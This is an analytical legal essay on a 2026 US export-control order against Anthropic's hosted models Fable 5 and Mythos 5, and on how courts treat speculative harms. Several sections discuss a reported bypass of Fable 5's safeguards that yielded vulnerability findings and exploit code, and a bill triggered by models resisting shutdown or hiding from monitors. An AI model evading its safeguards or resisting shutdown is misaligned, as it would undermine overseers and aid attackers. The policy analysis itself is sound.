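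These definitions are fairly exact about whom the rule is meant to stop, but the section does not specify how probable the diversion must be or how much the item must help. Lutnick did not specify either of these. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, notes that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

The ground also fits the order badly. A fear of Chinese or Russian military intelligence could justify barring users in those countries, and perhaps users elsewhere who might be acting for them, but it is much harder to see how it justifies barring a Canadian programmer. Commerce could argue that a narrower ban would be easy to evade because spies use false identities and foreign intermediaries. That argument has some force, but it would also apply to Americans acting as intermediaries. Mayer Brown accepts that the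 models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual support to the fear of foreign military use, but considers a worldwide licence requirement on that basis unprecedented.

The second provision, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, allows "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. It expressly mentions informing a person that an export needs a licence, which helps the government. But the text published by FindLaw limits these controls to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which calls for a process involving several departments and a public comment period.

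Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that Commerce had not carried out an interagency review and did not need one for an "is informed" letter (S&P Global, 2026). He may be right about letters under section 744.22, but that does not explain how the models came to be "identified" under section 4817. Commerce could perhaps rely on its 2018 request for comments on a list of candidate technologies, which included artificial intelligence. But that list only named the whole field for discussion, which is a weak substitute for identifying a technology that needs control.

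### Whether using a model is an export

Both provisions depend on an export or a similar transfer. If Anthropic had sent the model's weights to a laboratory in Beijing, that would clearly have been an export. But Fable 5 is a hosted model, so users receive its answers, not its weights.

Mayer Brown identifies three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS concluded that letting a foreign customer use software over the internet is not an export if the customer does not receive the software's source code or underlying technology. Companies relied on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June. Rozenshtein adds that in January the House passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend export controls to remote access. The bill suggests that legislators thought Commerce did not already have this power, although a later Congress's opinion is weak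 evidence of what an earlier law means.

The government needed the concept of a "deemed export" to cover foreign nationals inside the United States. Under the export regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that answering someone's question does not "release" the model, because the user sees neither its weights nor its design. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone does not count as a release.

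Commerce's best reply is that users can extract a model's abilities without seeing its weights. In distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train a copy with some of the same skills. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the essay cites a precedent against this reply from the rules on software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and can read, but not object code, the version that a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct source code from object code. The rule therefore tolerates some risk that a foreigner will work backwards to the controlled technology. Commerce could answer that distilling a model is now far easier than reconstructing source code, but Lutnick did not make that factual claim in his letter.

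Rozenshtein suggests treating the model's answers as the export instead. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that taught someone to build a controlled cyber weapon might qualify. This theory fits the danger much better and would also support a narrower order against particular kinds of answer. However, Lutnick imposed the licence requirement on the two models and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

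The legal case for applying the order therefore seems weak for ordinary users and stronger for employees who could obtain the weights. If the order had covered only the weights, the public could have kept using Fable 5.

### What each side said about the danger

The government's public case came mostly from David Sacks, a former White House adviser. In Rozenshtein's account, Sacks said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Sacks thought this bypass made a cyber weapon operable. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Sacks accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

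If this is accurate, the government had a serious argument. A developer that learns its safeguards do not work and declines to fix them or pause gives officials a reason to doubt its judgment about the next problem. But the letter contained no technical findings, and on the night of the order Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence.

Kessler told the House committee that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, Commerce's AI testing unit. He did not describe what CAISI had found before 12 June.

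In its own account, published later, Anthropic said that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to produce code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. It found that many weaker ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also found that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, and named eight, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

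Anthropic is an interested party. It had been selling Fable 5 for three days when the order arrived, and it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. It also chose the models, ran the comparison and published the result. In the post, Anthropic does not report how many attempts each model needed or how much the testers helped. These details matter because a model that succeeds once in fifty attempts with expert guidance is much less useful to an attacker than one that succeeds immediately.

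More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a security researcher who had seen the underlying work and considered it defensive research, not a bypass. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both its old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. CAISI's own test report would be better evidence than the company's summary.

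The two accounts of the bypass are partly compatible. Anthropic may have refused to withdraw Fable 5 before the order and then repaired the weakness after it. Within about two and a half weeks, the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. A repair was therefore possible, but the classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It remains unclear what officials asked for before 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and how long they gave the company to respond.

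Hoefer cites reporting of a third danger, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and officials worried it might copy the model's abilities (distillation). That report had a single source, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the matter. This concern would explain why Lutnick wrote about foreign military intelligence while Sacks talked about a bypass. But the three dangers need different remedies, namely better account security for a stolen login, a new filter for a broken safeguard, and customer query limits for distillation. Anthropic could not know which remedy would satisfy the government without knowing which danger officials had in mind.

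### A dispute about marginal risk

Most of the factual dispute is about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what other models and tools already make possible. Both sides accept that Fable 5 identified real vulnerabilities, but they disagree about whether this gave attackers anything new.

Hoefer contrasts two tests a government could use to decide when to control a model. The first is whether the model materially expands what an adversary can already do by other means. The second is whether the model has a sensitive capability at all, even if many other models have it too. Anthropic's defence assumes the first test. If GPT-5.5 can do the same work, switching off Fable 5 barely slows an attacker, but it does inconvenience Fable 5's customers.

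Hoefer's argument for the second approach is that nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof of novelty may act too late. The approach also requires less expertise, because an official has to test only one model, not everything else an attacker might use. But nearly every advanced model has some ability an official could call sensitive, so without a further requirement the government could target almost any company.

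The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking skills, and it was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. This does not prove that Commerce acted in bad faith, since officials may have had confidential evidence about Fable 5 alone. A published comparison with rival models would have helped settle the question.

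The marginal-risk defence is limited, however, because Anthropic compared other models only with what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. The government may have worried about what else the same bypass would let users do. Fable 5 contains the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If the bypass gave users access to those abilities, it would not matter that Haiku 4.5 could reproduce one modest example.

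Anthropic replies that the technique exposed none of Mythos 5's unique abilities, and that nobody had found a universal bypass, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. It says Fable 5's safeguards deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A user can therefore get past the outer part of that margin without reaching anything dangerous. This plausibly explains what Amazon found, but three days after launch, the lack of a known universal bypass was only modest evidence that none existed.

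The company has since proposed a way to score such findings and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The system would rate a bypass by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to make it work, and how easily others could discover it. The first criterion measures marginal risk. A regulator could use the other three to separate a minor flaw from the start of a more serious problem, although companies subject to the scores have an interest in setting them leniently.

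### What a court could have reviewed

Congress has removed most of the usual means of challenging an export-control decision. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts these decisions from the main parts of the Administrative Procedure Act. The Act therefore did not require Commerce to consult the public or hold a hearing, and a company could not use it to ask a judge whether the decision was arbitrary or lacked substantial evidence. Commerce must still offer a hearing before it imposes a civil penalty. Anthropic would thus have had more procedural protection when facing a fine for disobeying the order than it had when it received the order.

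Courts can still hear some claims that don't rely on the Act. A company can argue that an order violates the Constitution, for example its protection of free speech, or that officials acted entirely outside the powers Congress gave them. The U.S. Supreme Court keeps the second kind of claim narrow, so an ordinary mistake in applying the statute is not enough. A judge might therefore have decided whether using a model counts as an export, but probably not whether Fable 5 was dangerous.

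Anthropic negotiated over the order instead of suing, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, went to court. The San Jose company, which makes software for lawyers, had built its product on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers in Canada. On 23 June it filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, asking a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and claiming that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the export-control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

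Legion also argued that the models were "informational materials", a category that American sanctions law protects so that people can exchange works such as books and films across borders. That protection belongs to a different statute from the one Commerce used, but section 4817 forbids controls on any technology the protection covers, which gives the argument some basis in the text. Legion would still have had difficulty persuading a judge that a program that writes new answers resembles a book.

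No judge appears to have ruled on this. Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion, reports in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that Legion dropped the case after access returned. The government therefore kept its theory that access can be an export without having to defend it. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process for testing models before release.

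The settlement may have mattered more than the lawsuit. Steptoe reports that Anthropic agreed to search for security flaws in its own models, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use. No statute required these commitments, and Anthropic made them while its main product was under threat. They may still be sensible precautions, and the company had volunteered for similar work before.

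### The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" designation

The government had acted against Anthropic earlier in 2026 under a law that defines more clearly what officials must find. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk. The designation keeps a supplier out of defence contracts but does not take its product off the public market.

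Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a sensitive government system to spy on or disrupt it. Before excluding a supplier, officials must obtain a risk assessment. They must also find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.

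Anthropic sued in California and in Washington. In March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, blocked the designation while the case continued. She found that it was probably unlawful, because openly insisting on limits in a contract does not make a company look like a saboteur. She also found that the government was probably punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under a second procurement statute while it considered that case. Both rulings were preliminary, and Anthropic was still fighting the designation in mid-June.

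The definition helped Anthropic because Lin could compare it with the facts, asking who the adversary was and what sabotage anyone feared. "Unacceptable risk" gives a judge much less to compare with the facts, even if the judge has the power to review the finding. But a definition does not guarantee quick relief, as the Washington court's refusal shows.

### The same facts under the July bills

Six days after the order, four members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence and criteria he had used. They also asked whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade him to lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Two of the four, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, later sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act respectively.

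Lieu's bill would almost certainly not have authorised the June order. Fable 5 had not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything from a monitor, or caused deaths or heavy damage. Even if an official read "loss of control" broadly enough to cover the bypass, the known example came from Amazon's researchers, and the bill excludes structured testing. The reported intrusion by a group linked to China would not have qualified either, because unauthorised access to a model is not one of the bill's four events.

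The FRONTIER Act comes closer, because it allows action based on a risk. But a few minor vulnerabilities do not support a finding of catastrophic risk. Evidence that the bypass gave access to Mythos 5's full abilities might support one, since a skilled attacker could use them against hospitals or power grids. Anthropic's comparison with other models would then have mattered less, because Anthropic itself said no other model matched Mythos 5.

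On the public evidence, the facts did not meet any of the grounds in either bill. The FRONTIER Act might still have let Commerce suspend the model for a few weeks under a provisional order. But Commerce would have had to give notice or justify the urgency in writing, which would probably have left a record of what officials asked for and whether the company refused.

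## How courts treat harm that has not yet happened

An official who wants to withdraw a model because of what it might do has to apply both a risk threshold and a standard of proof. For example, in the finding "it is more likely than not that the yearly chance of harm exceeds 1 in 1,000", the risk threshold is 1 in 1,000 and the standard of proof is "more likely than not". A legislature can change either one independently.

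Merging the two into "harm is more likely than not" would rule out action against rare disasters. A catastrophe with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 becomes more likely than not only after almost 700 years. The merged test also doesn't account for how bad the harm would be, so it would allow action against a 60% chance of a small data leak but not against a 10% chance of an epidemic.

The opposite confusion is to treat a low risk threshold as permission to act on weak evidence. An official with only a rumour could then argue that nobody can rule out a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, which is probably true of any advanced model. If the law treats the level of risk and the strength of the evidence as separate questions, the official still needs evidence that the chance is that high.

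Even the two-part finding loses some information. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 100 if a bypass of a model's safeguards works reliably, and 1 in 100,000 if it doesn't. Experts think it 30% likely that the bypass works reliably. The weighted average is then about 1 in 330, three times the threshold of 1 in 1,000. Yet the official cannot find it more likely than not that the chance exceeds the threshold, because the experts think it probably doesn't. A statute could apply the threshold to the average instead, but some orders would then rest on a scenario that the experts think is probably false.

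Judges have worked on these questions for fifty years, mostly in cases about chemicals, medicines and food. They seldom use the terms "risk threshold" and "standard of proof" together, but their rulings usually depend on one or the other.

### A smaller chance of a greater harm

The most useful American precedent is about leaded petrol. The Clean Air Act of 1970 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) control a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the EPA concluded that lead from car exhausts posed "a significant risk of harm", particularly to city children, and ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol over five years. Refiners and makers of lead additives challenged the order, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, decided the case in *Ethyl Corporation v. EPA* (1976).

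The EPA's evidence was suggestive but incomplete. Cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air, and nobody disputed that lead is poisonous in high concentrations. But most people took in more lead from food than from any other source, and flaking paint was the main known cause of severe poisoning in children. The EPA also believed that children were swallowing street dust that contained lead from car exhaust, but two of its own officials had written in a memo that none of the studies cited for this theory directly implicated exhaust lead in harm to anyone.

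The companies argued that the EPA had to prove actual harm, or at least that harm was probable. The court rejected this argument by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that a hurricane can endanger a town even if it misses, so "endanger" covers harm that may never occur. It added that danger depends on both the probability and the severity of harm, so no fixed probability is required, and a smaller chance of a greater harm can be enough.

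The majority also relaxed what the EPA had to prove about the facts. The agency did not need "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" and could draw on trends, preliminary data and theoretical projections, though not on "hunches or wild guesses". The ruling on probability and severity sets the risk threshold, while this separate ruling concerns the quality of evidence needed to show that lead reaches it.

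Judge Wilkey's dissent is mostly about evidence. He was willing to assume that a significant risk was enough, but he thought the EPA had not shown one. He thought it was not even probable that small children swallowed lead from exhausts, because children young enough to eat dirt do not play in busy streets. An official who only has to show a significant risk can therefore still lose if a judge insists on proof of each step leading to the harm.

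The majority's approach, applied to AI, would let an official act against an obedient model that could help someone make a biological weapon, even if nobody had tried to use it that way. The official could combine tests of the model with evidence about who wants such weapons and what usually stops them. Some steps in this reasoning would be uncertain, and the official would have to give reasons for each step.

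The limits of the trade-off between probability and severity are less clear. At one point the majority called the required risk "inversely proportional" to the harm. Taken literally, this means that if a 1% chance of 100 deaths is enough, a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths is also enough, because each equals one expected death. But the majority added in a footnote that the principle has limits, and cited an earlier case in which the chance of the worst kind of nuclear accident was so low that regulators needed to give it only minimal consideration. An AI developer whose model was estimated to have a very small chance of causing a very large disaster would rely heavily on that footnote.

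The EPA was making a general rule for a whole industry, after years of public comment. The D.C. Circuit expressly contrasted the reasons it expected for such a policy choice with the formal findings of a case against a particular party. An order to withdraw one company's model looks more like a case against a particular party, so a judge might well ask for firmer facts.

### What one product adds

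*Ethyl* also bears on marginal risk. The company argued that exhaust lead had to be dangerous "in and of itself", without counting the lead that people got from food and paint. The judges rejected this argument with an example. If air and diet each contributed 30 micrograms of lead to a given quantity of blood, neither amount would be dangerous alone, but the combined 60 would threaten health. If regulators had to judge each source alone, they could not act against either.

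A government could use this reasoning against a developer who argues that its model adds little to what rivals already offer. The analogy with lead is fairly strong for risks that grow with the number of models. It is weaker for other risks, because identical instructions don't add up the way doses of lead do in the body. If four models already reliably explain a step in making a weapon, a fifth that explains the same step gives an attacker nothing new. The fifth adds more if each model usually refuses, because the attacker then has one more set of safeguards to try.

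The fuel statute had another safeguard that would suit AI. Before prohibiting an additive completely, the EPA had to find that whatever replaced it would be less dangerous. Withdrawing a well-guarded model might push its users towards a poorly guarded one, and a similar requirement would make officials consider that first.

### Acting on an unproved theory

The *Ethyl* majority relied on a case with even less certain evidence. The Reserve Mining Company was discharging mineral waste containing asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, which supplied drinking water to Duluth and other towns. Scientists knew that breathing asbestos caused cancer but only suspected that swallowing it did. The federal water-pollution statute applied to pollution "endangering the health or welfare of persons".

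In *United States v. Reserve Mining Company*, the trial judge found a serious health hazard while admitting that nobody could say how large it was. Asbestos diseases take 15 to 20 years to develop, so a lack of cases in Duluth proved little. On appeal, the Eighth Circuit (1975) agreed that the "potential threat to the public health" was grave enough for the law to recognise. It relied on an "acceptable but unproved medical theory" and did not find that cancer was probable.

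The court also did not estimate the chance that the theory was right, or how many people would fall ill if it was. It found the legal ground satisfied without setting a risk threshold. That helped the people of Duluth, who could not wait two decades for the data, but it would be less helpful to a company trying to work out in advance how much risk is too much. The court also referred to "reasonable medical concern". The obvious counterpart for AI is concern among respected researchers who can describe a disaster in detail but cannot say how likely it is.

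### Making the agency show the size of the risk

The U.S. Supreme Court was more demanding in 1980, in a case about benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1, without direct evidence of leukaemia at 10 parts per million. OSHA assumed that no level of a cancer-causing substance was safe unless industry clearly proved otherwise, and set the limit as low as industry could manage.

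The statute authorised standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". Justice Stevens, writing the main opinion, reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of all risk, because many everyday activities carry some risk. OSHA therefore bore the burden of first showing that it was at least more likely than not that long-term exposure to 10 parts per million presented "a significant risk of material health impairment". As in the 1 in 1,000 example, "more likely than not" applies to the existence of a significant risk, so OSHA did not have to show that any worker's death was probable.

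Only two other justices joined that part of his opinion, although a majority agreed that the benzene limit was invalid. The government still came to treat the test as binding. A Department of Justice brief describes how the Labor Secretary later applied the "significant risk analysis" to cottonseed mills. Medical experts agreed that the dust there was biologically active and recommended monitoring the workers' health, but the Secretary found too little evidence of a significant risk to justify tighter limits and chose a milder response.

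Stevens gave two examples of what "significant" might mean. A one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not count, but a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well. That leaves a millionfold range between them. The industry estimated in testimony that benzene would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers, or about one in 2,000 for each worker over a 45-year career. That is close to the petrol vapour example, but the justices did not decide whether the risk was significant.

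A legislature should be careful about applying the 1 in 1,000 figure from this case to AI, because Stevens was describing the risk to one person. If a million workers each face a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, about a thousand of them will die. A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a single attack is different because nobody dies in most years, but thousands might die in the year an attack happens. The Court had no reason to consider how much a society should give up to avoid a rare loss of that size.

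Stevens separated the facts from the policy more clearly than the judges in *Ethyl*. In a footnote, he agreed with Justice Marshall, who was dissenting, that evidence can establish the level of a risk but cannot by itself settle whether people should tolerate it. OSHA needed substantial evidence of the level of risk. Whether to tolerate that risk was largely a policy judgment, and the Court left open how closely judges should review such judgments. For an AI model, the chance that a bypass succeeds and the likely number of attackers are questions of fact, but whether the resulting danger justifies taking a useful product away from millions of people is a policy judgment.

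The opinion allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions if "a body of reputable scientific thought" supported them, even if they led it to overprotect workers. An AI authority could similarly assume that attackers were fairly skilled, or that a weakness found once would spread. But it could not assume that every capability was dangerous until the developer proved otherwise, unless the legislature had put the burden of proof on the developer. Congress has done that for pesticides, whose makers must show that their products are still safe.

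Marshall and three colleagues thought the majority had asked for numbers that science could not supply. OSHA issued the same limit of 1 part per million again in 1987, this time with an estimate of the deaths it would prevent, which showed that the risk could be quantified. But workers had gone without the stricter limit for most of a decade. An AI model might be obsolete before an authority finished a comparable study.

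### Using a failure rate as the ground

Car-safety law reduces the need to forecast harm by counting past failures. In the 1960s General Motors sold pickup trucks with about 810,000 wheels of a type that sometimes broke. The law required the company to notify owners of any safety-related "defect", which it defined to include a defect "in performance". General Motors argued that the wheels were sound and that owners had overloaded their trucks.

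In *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), Judge Leventhal held for the D.C. Circuit that a part is defective if it has "a significant number of failures in normal operation". The government did not have to show why the wheels broke. Normal operation included misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, such as some overloading. The company could avoid that finding only by proving that the owners' abuse was unforeseeable, and the court sent the case back because foreseeability was still in dispute.

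The government had statements from 160 owners reporting 436 failures, and its statistician estimated that it could have documented 1,503 if it had contacted every owner it knew had reported one. Even the larger number is less than 0.2% of the wheels. The federal trial court in Washington explained in *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1987) that a "significant" number of failures only has to be more than trivial, not a large percentage. Once the government shows a significant number of failures, the manufacturer has to rebut the presumption of a defect.

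The D.C. Circuit considered severity in a later case about carburettors that could set engines on fire. General Motors argued that the risk was not "unreasonable". The judges applied what they called a "commonsense" reading and held that a hazard as serious as a sudden engine fire was a safety defect if at least some fires were certain to happen in future. The fires that had already happened were proof of this continuing risk.

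This approach would suit AI safeguards. An authority could count how often a model gave prohibited help when users asked for it, and a statute could allow an order if the failure rate reached a set level. The finding would then rest on observed events, even though the order was meant to prevent something worse. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the users had broken its terms of service, since attempts to trick a model are about as foreseeable as the overloading of pickup trucks.

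But a safeguard can fail without releasing anything dangerous, unlike a broken wheel, which is dangerous in itself. Anthropic made this argument about Fable 5, claiming that the reported bypass got past only an outer safety margin. A useful failure rate would therefore count only answers that gave real help with serious harm, and people would disagree about which answers qualified.

Evidence that a failure occurred can also be doubtful. In *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988), the government claimed that the rear wheels of certain cars locked too early during braking and caused skids. Drivers skid for many reasons, and the government had no collection of broken parts as evidence. The D.C. Circuit called this "a starkly different situation" from the wheels case, and the government lost. Logs of a hosted model's answers resemble the broken wheels because they are direct evidence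 of what the model did. Malicious software found on a victim's computer is more like the skids, since an AI model may or may not have written it.

The government's burden in the wheels case was low, but the remedy was also mild. The order required General Motors to send letters to owners and left the trucks on the road. A legislature that wanted a failure rate to trigger withdrawal would have reason to set the rate higher or require a further finding.

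### Why a ban needs more support

*Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA* (1975) shows how the remedy can vary with the evidence. The trial judge had ordered Reserve Mining's plant to stop its discharges immediately, which would have closed it. The Eighth Circuit upheld the injunction but gave the company a reasonable time to stop dumping in the lake. The plant produced 12% of the country's iron ore, and the judges considered the danger neither "imminent" nor "certain", according to *Compromise on taconite*, an article by Resources. They treated the plant's air pollution more strictly because the link between breathing the fibres and cancer was better established.

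A court could handle a hosted model in much the same way. It might give the developer a few weeks to repair a safeguard while the model stayed available if the evidence of a grave risk were weak, or stop the model at once if the evidence were strong. This method works badly when a developer is about to publish a model's weights, because allowing a reasonable time would allow the release. The mildest effective order may then be one that delays publication.

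American law on asbestos went further and made an agency justify its choice of remedy step by step. The Toxic Substances Control Act let the EPA act when there was "a reasonable basis to conclude" that a chemical presented an "unreasonable risk". But the agency had to use the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection and support its rule with substantial evidence. In 1989 the EPA ordered a phased ban on nearly all products containing asbestos. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court overturned most of the ban.

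The judges did not doubt that asbestos kills. The EPA estimated that the ban would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on how it valued future benefits, at a cost of roughly $450 million to $800 million. Its mistake was to compare the ban only with having no new rules, without working out whether warning labels or exposure limits would have reduced the risk enough. The judges held that the agency had to consider these milder options first, and that by choosing the harshest remedy it had taken on the heaviest burden of justification. They also criticised it for neglecting the dangers of substitutes, such as asbestos-free brakes that might not work as well.

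If Congress adopted this rule for AI, an official could not shut down a model just because it posed an unreasonable risk. The official would need evidence that closing certain accounts, blocking certain requests or limiting access to vetted users would leave too much of that risk in place. That would have been hard for the Commerce Department to show in June 2026, since it later allowed Mythos 5 to return under this kind of restriction. The EU's principle of proportionality leads to a similar comparison but is less strict about working through every option.

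The decision also shows how such a rule can stop a regulator from acting. Studying every alternative to a ban takes years, and a company can nearly always suggest one more. The EPA did not use that power to ban another existing chemical until after Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016, and it banned the one kind of asbestos still in use only in 2024. Requiring a regulator to compare two or three realistic alternatives would give a developer most of the protection and take much less time.

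Courts have been stricter about emergency powers, which usually let an agency act before a full hearing. American pesticide law allowed the EPA to suspend a product at once only if there was an "imminent hazard". In a 1972 case that the D.C. Circuit quoted in *Ethyl*, the judges took this to mean a "substantial likelihood" of serious harm during the year or two that the ordinary procedure would take. This reading is sensible because it ties the emergency to the harm that waiting would allow. It could help settle what "imminent" means in the FRONTIER Act. A harm three years away might not be imminent if it came from a hosted model, which the government could still restrict later, but the planned release of a model's weights next week would be closer to meeting the standard.

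### The precautionary principle in EU law

European courts reach some of the same results through the precautionary principle. Broadly, it allows public authorities to take protective measures while scientists are still uncertain whether a risk exists or how large it is. The EU treaties mention it only for environmental policy, but the courts also apply it to health and safety.

The leading case is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99), which the EU's Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, decided in 2002. Farmers were feeding animals small amounts of the antibiotic virginiamycin to make them grow faster. Some scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to bacteria that infect people. EU legislation allowed an additive only if there were no "serious reasons" of health for reserving it for medical use. The Council, which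 represents member state governments, withdrew approval in 1998, although the EU's scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, where the concern was first raised.

The judges upheld the ban. They held that EU institutions may act before the "reality and seriousness" of a risk become fully apparent, but not on a "purely hypothetical" risk. The available scientific data must adequately support the concern. The institutions had to carry out as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed and show enough evidence to conclude objectively that the additive posed a risk.

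The court also divided the work between scientists and politicians. Scientists assess how probable and how serious the harm is, and the political institutions decide what probability and severity are too much for society to accept. The judges largely left that decision, in effect a risk threshold, to the institutions, so a company has little chance of persuading the court that a risk is too small to matter. It does better to challenge the evidence. If the institutions reject their own experts' advice, as the Council did, they have to give reasons of at least the same scientific quality.

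If the European Commission asked a provider to withdraw a model under Article 93 of the AI Act, it could rely on *Pfizer* and would not have to show that an attack was probable. But it would need a proper assessment of that model, because general warnings about advanced AI would be too hypothetical. If its scientific panel had examined the model and found nothing, the Commission would have to answer the panel's reasoning in detail.

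*Artegodan v Commission* (T-74/00), which the same court decided two months later, deals with who must prove what. EU medicines law required authorities to suspend or revoke a medicine's approval if it proved "harmful in the normal conditions of use", did not work, or had a different composition from the one declared. In 2000 the Commission ordered member states to withdraw several appetite suppressants, chiefly because experts had come to believe that an obesity treatment should produce lasting weight loss.

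A company that wants approval for a medicine has to prove that it is safe and effective, but the court held that an authority that wants to withdraw an approval bears the burden of proof. That burden is fairly light. The authority needs "solid and convincing evidence" that raises reasonable doubts about safety or effectiveness, but it does not have to settle the scientific dispute. The Commission still lost, because it lacked the legal power to issue the orders and had no new data about the drugs, only a stricter view of what they should achieve. The Commission appealed, and the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, upheld the result solely because the Commission lacked that power, so the rest of the ruling has somewhat less authority.

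Under *Artegodan*, the authority needs new data but does not have to prove danger, as under the American ground for withdrawing drugs whose safety is no longer shown. An authority following *Artegodan* could not withdraw a model solely because evaluators had lowered the score at which they called it dangerous. A new test that revealed a capability nobody had measured before would count as new data.

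The precautionary principle has limits where the legislation is specific. Prosecutors charged Giorgio Fidenato, an Italian farmer, with planting a genetically modified maize that the EU had authorised but Italy had banned by emergency decree. Italy relied on new studies by two of its research institutes, but the European Food Safety Authority examined them and found nothing to change its earlier conclusion that the maize was safe. The EU regulation allowed emergency measures only where it was "evident" that a product was "likely to constitute a serious risk". The trial judge asked the Court of Justice whether precaution could justify the ban.

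In *Fidenato* (C-111/16, 2017), the Court held that a member state had to satisfy the regulation's own conditions, and that the precautionary principle could not relax them. The Court's main reason was that the maize had already had a full scientific assessment before reaching the market, so there was less need for precaution afterwards.

That reason mostly does not apply to AI models, because companies can release them in Europe without the EU's prior approval. A court might therefore allow the Commission more room for precaution with a new model than Italy had with an approved crop. If lawmakers later required approval before release, developers would have a good argument for stricter conditions on withdrawal, because the authority would already have had a chance to object. Drafters should also choose their words carefully, since Italy might have won *Fidenato* if the regulation had required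 only a reasonable concern.

### Who decides what the words mean

In *Ethyl*, the judges gave "great deference" to the EPA's interpretation of "will endanger". The U.S. Supreme Court ended this kind of deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), when it overruled a forty-year-old doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means, although they may find the agency's view persuasive.

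*Ethyl* would probably be decided the same way today, because the majority also concluded that the EPA had read the statute correctly. The new rule matters more for statutes that nobody has interpreted yet. If the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act became law, the Secretaries of Commerce and Homeland Security would have to apply them, but courts would have the final say on whether "imminent" in the first covers a harm that is years away and what "loss of control" means in the second. A developer with a weak case on the facts might therefore do better to dispute what the statute means.

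After *Loper Bright*, judges still defer to an agency's factual findings and policy choices. The U.S. Supreme Court stressed this in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about the environmental study for a railway in Utah, when it told lower courts to give substantial deference to an agency's scientific and predictive judgments. An agency's finding that a model could help someone make a weapon would get the same deference.

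Congress can also give an agency discretion over the risk threshold. The Court acknowledged in *Loper Bright* that words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable" leave an agency some flexibility, and that a statute can expressly authorise an agency to define a term. A judge would then check that the agency had stayed within that power and had reasoned sensibly. If legislators want an official to set the threshold, they should say so in the statute. If they prefer to set it themselves, a number would leave judges much less to interpret than a word such as "material" or "unacceptable".

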